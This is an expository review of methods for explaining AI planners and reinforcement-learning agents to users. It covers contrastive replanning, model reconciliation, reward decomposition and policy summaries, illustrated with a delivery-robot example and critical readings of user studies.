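The robot had already found the door locked by the time its owner learned that the long corridor would have been quicker. If the robot uses a planner, the owner can read the plan at the junction and question it while there is still time to change it. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, argue that this matters most when a plan is expensive or risky to carry out, as in drilling an oil well, because someone has to authorise the plan and answer for the result.

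### What a planner works from

A classical planner needs a model of the task, which contains an initial state (the facts that hold at the start), a goal (the facts that must hold at the end) and a list of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects that change the facts. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches that action and the goal holds at the end. It is optimal if no valid plan has a lower total cost.

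| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | At the junction | At the door | 2 |
| Go through the door | At the door, door open | Parcel delivered | 2 |
| Walk back | At the door | At the junction | 2 |
| Take the long corridor | At the junction | Parcel delivered | 8 |

Suppose the planner's initial state lists the door as open, although it is locked on 20% of trips. The shortest plan is then to walk to the door and go through it, which takes 4 steps. The planner's model contains all the facts and rules that make this plan valid and short, so a person can change one, run the planner again and see how the plan changes before the robot moves. Some learned agents, such as the game-playing program MuZero, also search ahead internally, but they don't use a list of facts and rules that people can edit.

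### Planning again with the user's alternative

Krarup and colleagues answer questions of the form "why A rather than B?" by making the planner find a plan with B in it. They call this model restriction, and it works as follows:

1. The user chooses a question from a fixed set of forms and fills in the actions, for example "Why does the plan not use the long corridor?"
2. The software turns the user's alternative into a constraint and adds it to the model.
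3. The same planner solves the restricted problem.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model.
5. The interface shows the two plans and their costs side by side, with colours for added, removed and rescheduled actions.
6. The user accepts one of the plans or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

The planner needs no changes, because the software writes the constraint in the planner's own language. To force the long corridor into the plan, the software adds a fact, "has taken the long corridor", makes it an effect of taking that corridor, and includes it in the goal. To forbid an action, the software adds a fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it to be true at the end.

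When forced to plan through the long corridor, the planner returns an 8-step plan, which shows the owner that the alternative would take twice as long as the 4-step plan. But the size of this gap depends on the planner's assumption about the door. Over many trips the short corridor averages 5.6 steps, so its real advantage is 2.4 steps, not 4.

Krarup and colleagues give the example of a warehouse in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves. In the original plan, which takes 20 minutes, Tom visits a shelf that holds a pallet and leaves without it, and Jerry collects it later. When the user asks why Tom doesn't load the pallet, the planner produces a second plan in which Tom has to load it, and this plan takes 23.5 minutes. The user has to compare the two lists of actions to work out why the second plan is slower. A robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet, so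 Tom must first set up the destination shelf and then come back for the pallet, which keeps Jerry waiting.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint without doing what the user had in mind. In Cashmore and colleagues' earlier version of the system, the user wanted Tom to load the pallet on first reaching the shelf. In the resulting plan, Tom picks the pallet up and puts it straight back down, and Jerry delivers it. Krarup and colleagues added facts to the model that track whether a forced action contributes to a goal, but the planner can get around these too. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the answer is a 29-minute plan in which Tom carries a pallet to shelf 4, unloads it, picks it up again and continues.

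Krarup and colleagues tested whether the method is fast enough for a conversation by generating random questions about 12 problems from planning competitions, which gave 840 restricted problems. The median extra planning time was below 4 seconds for each of the 12. The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the restricted problems. It failed most often when the constraint removed an action (30 of 120 cases), the constraint that people's questions most often call for.

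Some of the random constraints led to better plans. In one case, replacing a single action cut the length of the plan by a third, from 256 to 171 time units. The correct answer to "why A rather than B?" would have been that the planner's search had missed B. Model restriction works with any planner because it doesn't examine how the planner works, so it can reveal that a better plan exists but can't explain why the planner missed it. Even when B is worse according to the model, that may not be why the planner chose A, because it may never have compared the two.

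### What people asked, and what they thought of the answers

The seven forms of question come from Krarup and colleagues' first study, in which 15 people with no background in planning watched animations of three plans. In one a family crossed a river, in another trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and in the third a robot arranged objects on a grid. Participants rewatched each animation until they had no more questions. (The table combines three forms that deal with timing.)

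| Form of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 |
| Why A at this point rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does A happen at this time? | 14 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B? | 10 |
| Anything else | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues count all but the last row as contrastive, which is 90% of the 168 questions. They interpret a plain "why A?" as "why A rather than not A?". People named an action they had expected instead in only 35 questions (21%). The study is good evidence that people question particular choices in a plan, but weaker evidence that they usually have a definite alternative in mind.

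In the second study, 20 volunteers questioned the warehouse plan for as long as they found it useful. For 10 of them, the interface highlighted the costs and the differences between the plans. The other 10 could ask the same questions but saw the two plans side by side with nothing highlighted. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The group with highlighting also asked more questions (5.1 on average, against 3.7) and spent slightly longer with the system (24 minutes, against 21).

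The reported p-value for the difference in satisfaction, about 0.0000001, is too small for a t-test on 20 people with the reported t of 5.57. The test apparently counted each person's several ratings as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Both groups also received alternative plans, so the experiment compares two displays and can't show whether contrastive answers are better than none. It measured satisfaction but not whether people understood the plan. Several participants wanted the reasoning behind an action, which neither display offered, and one would have liked it as a sentence.

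Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tested such sentences on 100 online participants, who rated seven kinds of explanation for robot routes on three maps. The reasons came from comparing the available moves. In one example, the expected distance to the destination was 5.7 steps after moving east and 9.7 after moving south. Participants rated their understanding and trust higher when "because it leads to the shortest route" was added to a bare description of a move. Explaining only the critical steps, where the best and worst moves have clearly different results, saved participants time but lowered both ratings. These ratings are again opinions, so they don't measure how much each version taught people.

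### Correcting the user's model

Comparing the 4-step plan with an 8-step one doesn't help an owner who believes that the door is locked, because the 4-step plan looks impossible to them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, trace such disagreements to a difference between the robot's model and the user's. In their method, an explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model.

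Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. If M_H is the user's model, the explanation is the smallest set of corrections E for which

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

Every correction must agree with the robot's own model. In the owner's model, the robot's plan has infinite cost, and the lowest cost of any plan is 8. After the single correction "the door is open", both values are 4, so the robot's plan makes sense. If the owner also wrongly believed that the long corridor takes 10 steps, the robot could leave that error uncorrected, since the short corridor would have the lower cost either way. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a 2022 book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, uses the same definition.

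The algorithm finds the smallest set by starting from the user's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on. It runs a planner on each corrected model to check whether the robot's plan is now optimal. Ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations of corrections. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' test problems, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The explanations could be much shorter than a full list of differences. In four planetary rover problems, one or two corrections out of ten were enough.

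A minimal explanation can stop justifying a plan once the user learns more about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot called Fetch, which must tuck its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm, and the minimal explanation is that it can't move otherwise. If the user later learns that the robot must also crouch, the plan looks wrong again because it has no separate crouching step. A longer explanation avoids this by including that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

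A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the idea on people, using maps of a disaster site where rubble blocked some paths. In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. With no limit on length, most explanations listed every difference between the maps. When told to give as little information as possible, most participants produced the minimal set of corrections.

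In the second experiment, 27 participants judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely a workable one. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who requested an explanation then judged the route correctly. Correctness is an objective measure, unlike a satisfaction rating, but the experiment had no comparison group that had to judge the same routes without explanations.

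The definition assumes, perhaps too generously, that users can work out the best plan once their model is right. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. The robot could choose such routes to avoid surprising anyone, but their average cost was 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes.

The first experiment also suggested that an explanation given after the run can leave out facts that the run has revealed. At the junction, the robot has to tell the doubtful owner that the door is open, but it no longer needs to once the owner has watched it go through.

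### Finding out what the user expected

All of this requires the robot to know what the user believes, which it often doesn't. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes a dialogue for finding out. In each round, the robot offers an explanation, the user evaluates it, and the robot uses the reply to infer what the user's model contains.

*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for decision-makers such as fire chiefs that lets users enter some or all of the plan they expected. The system still needs a model of the user's beliefs, but it can give a narrower explanation. It looks for the smallest set of corrections to those beliefs that rules out the user's plan, rather than a set that shows the suggested plan is better than every alternative.

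Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether people would choose this kind of explanation. They gave 35 students a simple delivery problem, asked them to pick the right plan and then showed them a different one. The suggested plan was impossible under the rules the students had read, because the researchers had held back two facts. Thirty-two students asked for an explanation. They could ask why the system had suggested its plan rather than any other, or why it had not suggested theirs. Twenty chose the general question and 12 (38%) chose the contrast with their own plan.

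This share is lower than the 90% in Krarup and colleagues' first study might suggest, but the two figures measure different things. The students chose between two prepared questions, and the general one is itself a comparison with all other plans. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that the students had no stake in the outcome, and expect experts with strong preferences to ask about their own plans more often.

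Students who asked the general question received both missing facts at once, while those who asked the contrastive question received the first fact and, on request, the second. Of the students who received the facts one at a time, 83% accepted the suggested plan, compared with 42% of those who received them together. However, the students chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the one-at-a-time group had at most 12 members. Acceptance also doesn't show that the students understood the plan.

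### "If you insist on A, you lose B"

A second plan shows one way of doing what the user wanted, but a user who is still deciding what to ask for may prefer to know what all possible plans have in common. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) presents a tool for this, based on a method by Eifler and colleagues. The method uses plan properties, which are yes-or-no statements about a plan, such as "the robot arrives within 6 steps". It searches for exclusions, which are pairs of property sets where no plan has both sets.

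Suppose the owner wants the robot to arrive within 6 steps, avoid the door and stop at a charging point in the long corridor. The robot can avoid the door and stop at the charging point on one trip, but doing either means taking the long corridor, which needs 8 steps. The explanation is therefore "if you insist on arriving within 6 steps, you lose both of the others". The tool reports each conflict as a minimal set of wishes, so dropping any one of them resolves that conflict. When the user's latest demand makes the task impossible, the tool reports only the conflicts that involve that demand.

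An exclusion is a stronger claim than a comparison of two plans, which can be wrong if the planner overlooked a better alternative. Proving an exclusion also takes more work, because the planner has to show that no plan exists for some combinations of properties, and each new property doubles the number of combinations. RADAR-X uses the same idea to find conflicts among the actions a user has requested. It took 30 seconds to find the two conflicts in a request with four actions.

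*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) puts a language model between the user and a planner of this kind. The planner computes the conflicts and the sets of goals the user could give up to resolve them. The language model then puts the answer into words, with instructions to use only what the planner supplied. This makes invented reasons less likely but can't rule them out. However, the wording can be checked against the planner's answer, which isn't possible when a language model writes the plan itself.

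### When there is no plan

If the door is locked and the parcel must arrive within 6 steps, the planner has no plan to explain. Krarup and colleagues' system does not explain such failures, but they describe two other approaches. Göbelbecker and colleagues (2010) look for "excuses", changes to the task that would make it solvable, such as an open door. Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) simplify the task until a plan exists, for instance by ignoring the lock. They then look for something that every plan for the simpler task must include, here going through the door, but that is impossible once the lock is restored.

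A planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists, since the planner may have run out of time. The problem is worse in hybrid systems, where quantities such as battery charge or water level change continuously between an agent's actions, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a planning problem has a solution. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025), a doctoral thesis that appeared online in 2026, extends contrastive explanation and model reconciliation to these systems.

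Sarwar answers contrastive questions by changing the model and planning again, much as Krarup and colleagues do. The user can ask for a different action, bar an action, limit how often it occurs or require it before or after a certain time. If the planner finds no plan, a further analysis tries to prove that the goal cannot be reached within a set bound. Such a proof does not rule out plans beyond that bound.

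To explain why no plan exists, Sarwar looks for a set of constraints that can't all be met together but could be if any one were removed. A robot's battery capacity, its speed and the distance to the door might form such a set. Another method identifies waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through and divides the task into smaller problems at those points. The user can then learn which part of the journey is impossible.

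### When the door turns out to be locked

On one trip in five, the robot's 4-step plan fails at the door, and the robot replans from there and ends up taking 12 steps. The explanation given at the junction, that the plan takes 4 steps and the alternative takes 8, correctly described the planner's model but was wrong about the trip. Checking the alternative plan against the original model wouldn't have caught the error, because that model contains the same assumption about the door.

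Now suppose the owner has just seen the caretaker lock the door. Model reconciliation would still correct the owner with "the door is open", because it only moves the user's model towards the robot's. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) says that the robot treats its own model as correct, although giving an explanation may reveal an error in it. Chakraborti and colleagues likewise allow the user to reply by asking for a change to the robot's model. If the owner does so at the junction, the robot takes the long corridor and saves 4 steps.

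This depends on the explanation mentioning the door. If it only compares 4 steps with 8, the owner has no reason to mention the caretaker. The explanation also goes out of date if the robot sets off and finds the door locked. The question "Why are you turning back?" is then about a new plan, which did not exist when the robot was at the junction.

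## How can an agent without an explicit plan explain what it expects to happen?

If the delivery robot learned its route by Q-learning, it has no plan for its owner to read at the junction. The owner can see only the Q-values, 4.4 and 2, which don't show what the robot expects to happen or when. Such an agent "expects" something only in the sense that it has learned an average of what followed in the past.

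*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down to four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These values are close, although flying up brings a single late reward and flying down a series of earlier ones.

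The robot's owner can recover the missing detail by simulating the robot's future behavior, or by training it to make predictions more detailed than a single number.

### Simulating the choice and its alternative

Simulation suits questions that propose an alternative, such as "Why do you go up and then right, instead of right until you reach a wall and then up?" To answer them, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, first turn the user's suggestion into a policy. They add a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions, large enough to make the agent prefer them:

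Q_user(s, a) = Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

For the delivery robot, a bonus of 2.5 would raise the long corridor's value from 2 to 4.5, just above the short corridor's 4.4. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the altered agent follows the suggestion for a while and then returns to its usual behaviour. It can also depart from the suggestion where another action is worth much more, which it couldn't do if the method forced the actions.

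The method then simulates both policies in a world model. At each step it takes the most probable next state, which produces one trajectory for the agent's policy and one for the user's. Classifiers translate the states into terms such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest". The explanation can list the good and bad outcomes that occur on the agent's trajectory but not on the user's.

The door is open on the robot's most probable trajectory, so the explanation would leave out the possibility that it is locked, as the planner's explanation did. This omission matters more when there are more chance events. In a corridor with four such doors, each open 80% of the time, all four would be open on only 41% of trips (0.8⁴), but the simulation would still show them all open. Van der Waa and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping the probabilities of all possible next states.

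In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and picked the one that better helped them understand the agent. The agent acted in a small grid world with traps, a forest and a monster. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of one action, and more information to less. The best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining a single action may have seemed pointless. The survey measured only what people preferred, not how well they understood the agent.

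Kim and colleagues let users describe the alternative more loosely. Someone who runs a system of pumps and water tanks might ask what a more cautious controller would do. A language model translates "cautious" into a number α between 0 and 1, and the software smooths the agent's actions:

new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

A value above 1 makes the controller more aggressive instead. The user can also propose a different rule, such as keeping a pump either on or off, and a language model writes it as a program to run in the simulator. Using GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7% of users' questions to the right explanation method. This figure does not measure whether people learned anything from the answers.

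### Recording the states an agent expects to reach

A simulation shows what an agent will do in the simulator, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that nobody can recover those learned expectations from Q-values alone. In its example, the agent can go to one of two states, and the best action in either state then earns 2 points. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, so nobody can tell from the Q-values which state the agent expects to reach.

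The proof is narrower than the paper's conclusion that no method applied after training can give such explanations. Running the trained agent in a simulator will show which way it goes, but not which future states went into the Q-value while the agent was learning.

Yau and colleagues therefore have the agent record this as it learns. For every state and action, it keeps a "belief map" H of how often it expects to visit each state and take each action afterwards. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map too:

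H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a))

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The update is the Q-learning rule with the reward replaced by 1(s, a). If both tables start at zero and each state-action pair has a fixed reward, multiplying each pair's expected visits by its reward and summing gives exactly the Q-value.

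For the robot's short corridor, the map would contain these expected visits:

| Part of the trip | Expected steps | Contribution to the Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| To the door | 2 | −2 |
| Beyond the door (2 steps on 80% of trips) | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Back to the junction (2 steps on 20% of trips) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Long corridor (8 steps on 20% of trips) | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Delivery | (happens once) | +10 |
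| **Total** | **5.6** | **4.4** |

The owner can now see that the robot's estimate includes a possible detour. But the map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show when anything happens.

The difference between expectation and behaviour matters most when an agent has learned something false. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The second agent's map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the chance of going bust on the next card. A simulation would not have revealed this mistake, because it deals cards at their true odds.

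In a taxi game, the researchers compared the maps for the best and second-best actions. In one position, the maps showed different but equally good routes, which the Q-values could not have shown. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

These maps quickly become large. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Yau and colleagues divided the possible situations into 162 coarse states with two actions each. A full set of maps needs 324 × 324 entries, or about 105,000. For larger problems, they suggest mapping concepts, such as whether a chess move will lead to a pinned knight, instead of states. A neural network can also learn the map, but the map is then no longer guaranteed to match the Q-values.

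### Splitting the Q-value by time

Temporal Reward Decomposition, the method that Towers and colleagues illustrate with the drone, replaces the Q-value with a list. The first n entries are the expected rewards at each of the next n steps, and the last entry is the expected total of everything later:

Q(s, a) = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ + rest

qᵢ = E[γⁱ⁻¹ × reward at step i]

The entries add up to the Q-value because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, even when the rewards depend on each other. For the robot's short corridor, with no discounting, the list is the weighted average of two possible trips:

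| | Steps 1 to 3 | Step 4 | Steps 5 to 11 | Step 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open (80%) | −1 each | 9 | – | – | 6 |
| Door locked (20%) | −1 each | −1 | −1 each | 9 | −2 |
| **List for the short corridor** | **−1 each** | **7** | **−0.2 each** | **1.8** | **4.4** |

The owner can see from the bottom row that the robot will most likely deliver at step 4, but that some trips last until step 12. The robot loses 1 point at each step, so an average of −0.2 at steps 5 to 11 means that it is still walking on 20% of trips. The number 4.4 shows none of this. But the list contains only rewards, so it includes nothing about a door.

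Subtracting the long corridor's list from the short corridor's shows where the short corridor's advantage of 2.4 comes from. The short corridor is 8 points ahead at step 4, when the robot usually delivers, and 0.8 ahead at each of steps 5 to 7. It is 9.2 behind at step 8, when the long corridor's delivery arrives, and 0.2 behind at each of steps 9 to 11. At step 12 it is 1.8 ahead.

The list can also mislead, because an average describes a single run well only when the runs are much alike. The average reward at step 4 is 7, but on any one trip it is either 9 or −1. The robot delivers only once per trip, at step 4 or step 12, but a reader who saw only the bottom row might think that a single trip brings a large reward at step 4 and a smaller one at step 12.

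### Training an agent to produce the list

The network learns the list from single steps of experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, where a′ is the action whose list has the highest total. Each entry then has its own training target:

| Entry for (s, a) | Target |
|---|---|
| q₁ | r |
| qᵢ, for i from 2 to n | γ × qᵢ₋₁(s′, a′) |
| rest | γ × (qₙ(s′, a′) + rest(s′, a′)) |

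The training loss is the average squared difference between the entries and their targets. A reward that is two steps away now will be one step away after the next move, so the targets are the next state's list shifted one place later. The robot's list is −1 and then 9 at an open door, and nine entries of −1 and then 9 at a locked door. Averaging these lists with weights of 80% and 20%, respectively, and shifting the result two places later gives the entries from step 3 onwards in the table of trips.

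Towers and colleagues also tried training the network on the total alone, as ordinary Q-learning does, but the entries did not settle at the right values. Many lists have the same total, and a loss that depends only on the total is the same for all of them.

Letting each entry cover several steps shortens the list, so the network needs a smaller output. Grouping the robot's steps in fours gives 4, −0.8 and 1.2. These still add up to 4.4, but they no longer show that the robot walks for three steps before any reward arrives.

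To test the method, the researchers converted agents that already played Atari games. A new network learned first from the old agent's recorded experience and then from its own play, with a penalty for departing from the old agent's choices. Training took about seven hours on one graphics processor and ran about 10% fewer steps per second than it does for an ordinary agent. The new agents played as well as the old ones. In Breakout, for example, the new agent scored 399 and the original scored 387.

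In Space Invaders, the list of expected rewards showed one about every eight or nine steps. Rewards in these examples are either 0 or 1, so each entry is also the probability of a reward at that step. The agent gave high probabilities to rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, but it spread the probability of the fourth reward over steps 30 to 40. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. The agent predicted a reward slightly sooner if it fired than if it waited, and the two lists were the same after that, so the choice affected only the predicted timing of the reward.

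They also made saliency maps for individual entries. In Breakout, the map for a reward one step ahead highlighted the ball, while the map for a reward 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks. This is plausible, but as with other saliency maps, only an experiment could confirm it.

These lists can reasonably be called faithful, because the agent chooses its actions by adding up the entries. However, only the total affects the choice, so if one entry is 2 points too high and another 2 points too low, the agent will behave correctly but give a wrong explanation. The list also comes from the retrained agent, so it is only indirect evidence of why the old agent made a past decision, even if the two have similar Q-values.

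### Giving the probability of each event

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the trouble with averages by predicting events as well as rewards. For the robot, the method would give an 80% chance of delivery at step 4 and a 20% chance at step 12. Either delivery can happen, unlike a reward of 7. The average reward at step 4 is still easy to calculate from these chances, as 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7. The method predicts each step separately, so the owner still has to know that only one of the deliveries can happen.

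The method learns a separate value for each horizon h, which is the total expected over the first h steps. After each step of experience, it updates that value as follows:

Qₕ(s, a) ← Qₕ(s, a) + α(r + γQₕ₋₁(s′, a′) − Qₕ(s, a))

In this rule, r is the reward (or 1 if the event of interest has just happened), and a′ is an action chosen by the policy being explained. Subtracting the value over one horizon from the value over the next longer one gives the result for a single step, after a correction for discounting. The robot's short corridor has a value of −3 over the first three steps and 4 over the first four, so step 4 contributes 7.

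The horizon values can be learned from exploratory behaviour, so they also cover actions the policy rejects. Comparing the forecasts for A and B can then answer "why A rather than B?" Learning each step's outcome directly would require runs of the policy itself, which rarely or never takes the actions it rejects.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Traffic gives each move a 10% chance of failing and wasting a unit of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi collecting the passenger at step 4 or 5 and delivering them at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and collecting the passenger from step 18 onwards. Comparing the forecasts shows that the taxi had learned to refuel when it had fewer than 10 units. A designer who considers this threshold too risky could raise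 the penalty for running out of fuel.

The researchers checked the forecasts against exact calculations. The average error was at most about 2.5 percentage points for any event, which they consider accurate. This average somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because an event such as a delivery is almost impossible at most steps and so is easy to forecast there. The largest errors were 12 to 28 points for chosen actions and 21 to 78 points for rejected ones. A contrastive explanation depends on the forecast for the rejected action, so it could occasionally be badly wrong.

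These forecasts also stop at a fixed horizon. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the first 40 steps can contribute at most 33 points to the Q-value, and later steps up to 67. Towers and colleagues' list does include the total for those later steps as its last entry.

### Splitting the reward by source

A Q-value also hides what the rewards are for. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the agent learn a separate Q-value for each type of reward and choose the action with the highest sum. For the robot, the types could be delivery and walking:

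| | Delivery | Walking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 10 | −5.6 | 4.4 |
| Long corridor | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **2.4** | **2.4** |

The parcel arrives either way, so the robot prefers the short corridor only because it expects to walk less. This table does not show when the delivery happens, and the list of rewards by step does not separate delivery from walking. Ruggeri and colleagues show how to combine the two, which splits the robot's 7 points at step 4 into 8 for delivery and −1 for walking.

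The differences become hard to read when there are many types of reward, as in the computer game Dota 2, which uses more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the comparison by finding the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose a lunar lander expects one action to earn 6 more points than another for landing safely and 3 more for staying upright, but 4 fewer for fuel. The 6 points for landing safely outweigh the 4 for fuel, so the explanation can leave out staying upright.

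The separate Q-values make sense only if they all describe the same future. An earlier method computed each one as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that type of reward. In a test grid, the resulting agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its value for gold was computed as if the agent would fetch some gold later, so every move except taking the treasure looked better than it was. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update all the values using the action with the best total, and prove that the values then converge to the correct ones when stored in a table.

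Designers can find faults in an agent by splitting its value estimate into parts. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended this method for that purpose to a broad class of algorithms that train a policy and a value estimate together. In *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested charts of the parts' values on non-experts.

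### Explaining an action by what it makes possible

People often explain an action by a later action that it allows. For example, a robot walks to the door so that it can go through, and going through gets the parcel delivered. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues (2020) call B the distal action and build explanations around it.

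The idea is based on 240 explanations that people wrote about agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Thirty participants first watched an agent play, either with no explanation or with one of two kinds. Each participant then predicted the agent's next action in eight new situations and explained its behaviour in their own words. One wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers for attacks.

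When Madumal and colleagues categorised the contents of participants' explanations, references to future actions were the third most common, after references to the agent's actions and to features of the game. This is evidence that people readily explain behaviour by referring to future actions, but the task probably encouraged it, because participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted what the agent would do next. StarCraft also suits such explanations, because players have to build some things before they can make others.

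A planner can find opportunity chains in its model, where being at the door is a precondition of going through it. A learned policy has no such list, so the method puts the explanation together from three parts:

- A small decision tree, trained to imitate the agent, supplies the conditions that led to the action, such as having too few soldiers.
- A causal graph, drawn by hand, shows how each action affects the game and leads to rewards. The method uses it to discard irrelevant conditions.
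- A recurrent neural network predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. The explanation includes this action only if it also appears in the graph's chain for the current action.

If a user asks why the agent is training a soldier instead of building barracks, the explanation is that it has fewer than 18 soldiers, the best number, and that training more enables an attack, which destroys enemy units and buildings. An explanation that left out the attack, the distal action, would link the soldiers directly to the goal.

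The decision tree is an imperfect copy of the agent. Across six test problems, it matched the agent's action between 68% and 97% of the time, so a condition taken from the tree may have played no part in the agent's choice. The distal action is also a prediction, which Madumal and colleagues describe as an approximation.

A study with 90 people then tested the explanations. Participants predicted what an agent would do next in two scenarios. In a third, they had to help the agent build something and chose their own next action. Distal explanations led to more correct answers than no explanation in all three scenarios. Compared with causal explanations that left out the distal action, they had a clear advantage only in the third scenario, where 81% of answers were correct rather than 50%. This may be because people helping an agent need to know what it is preparing to do, or because naming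 the next useful action nearly gave the answer away.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needs a world model or simulator to explain? | What has to be trained | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consequences (van der Waa and colleagues) | Yes | Classifiers that translate states into terms people understand | A world model, if none exists, has to be learned as well |
| Belief map (Yau and colleagues) | No | The map, while the agent itself is learning | A small number of states |
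| Rewards by step (Towers and colleagues) | No | The agent, with a larger output | For conversion, access to the old agent |
| Outcomes by step (Ruggeri and colleagues) | No | Separate predictors; the agent stays the same | Experience that includes rejected actions |
| Rewards by source (Juozapaitis and colleagues) | No | The agent, on separate rewards | A reward that divides into meaningful types |
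| Distal explanation (Madumal and colleagues) | No | A decision tree and a recurrent network | Recorded states and actions, and a causal graph |

Kim and colleagues chose simulation for their system because it can split an existing agent's rewards by time without retraining. To split them by source, the system has a language model rewrite the program that calculates the reward so that it returns each part separately. The user can check the new program by confirming that the parts add up to the original reward.

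An agent that can explain its expectations without a simulator may still need one in training. To learn what happens when it takes the long corridor, the robot has to take it sometimes. In a building, this adds only a few extra steps, but a car cannot safely try bad decisions on a public road.

An agent's owner may have recordings of it even if they can't retrain it or simulate its surroundings. For such agents, Towers developed explanations that show videos of what the agent did after similar decisions in the past.

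## Can recordings of past behaviour show people what an agent will do?

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has recordings of a few hundred trips. The owner can use these records of the past to predict how the robot will behave on the next trip, much as a football scout judges a player from old matches. Watching everything would take days, and most of the footage shows the robot walking along a corridor. A policy summary reduces the footage to a small set of moments that show how the agent generally behaves. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) describes the aim as presenting an agent's strategy and the behaviour to expect from it under different conditions.

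### Choosing the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced the best-known algorithm for making such summaries. It gives each state s a score for how much the choice of action matters there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

As the agent acts, the algorithm keeps the states with the highest importance scores and saves a short clip around each. In Amir and Amir's experiments, it selected five clips of 40 states each from 50 games of Pacman. Each clip ended 10 states after the important one, so viewers saw mostly what led up to it.

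Suppose the robot's long corridor passes the top of a staircase five steps before the delivery point, and that falling gives a reward of −20 and ends the trip. The last column of the table gives a different score, the gap between the best action and the second best.

| State | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Short corridor 4.4, long corridor 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
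| Locked door | Walk back 0, push the door again −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top of the stairs | Walk on 5, step back 3, step over the edge −20 | 25 | 2 |

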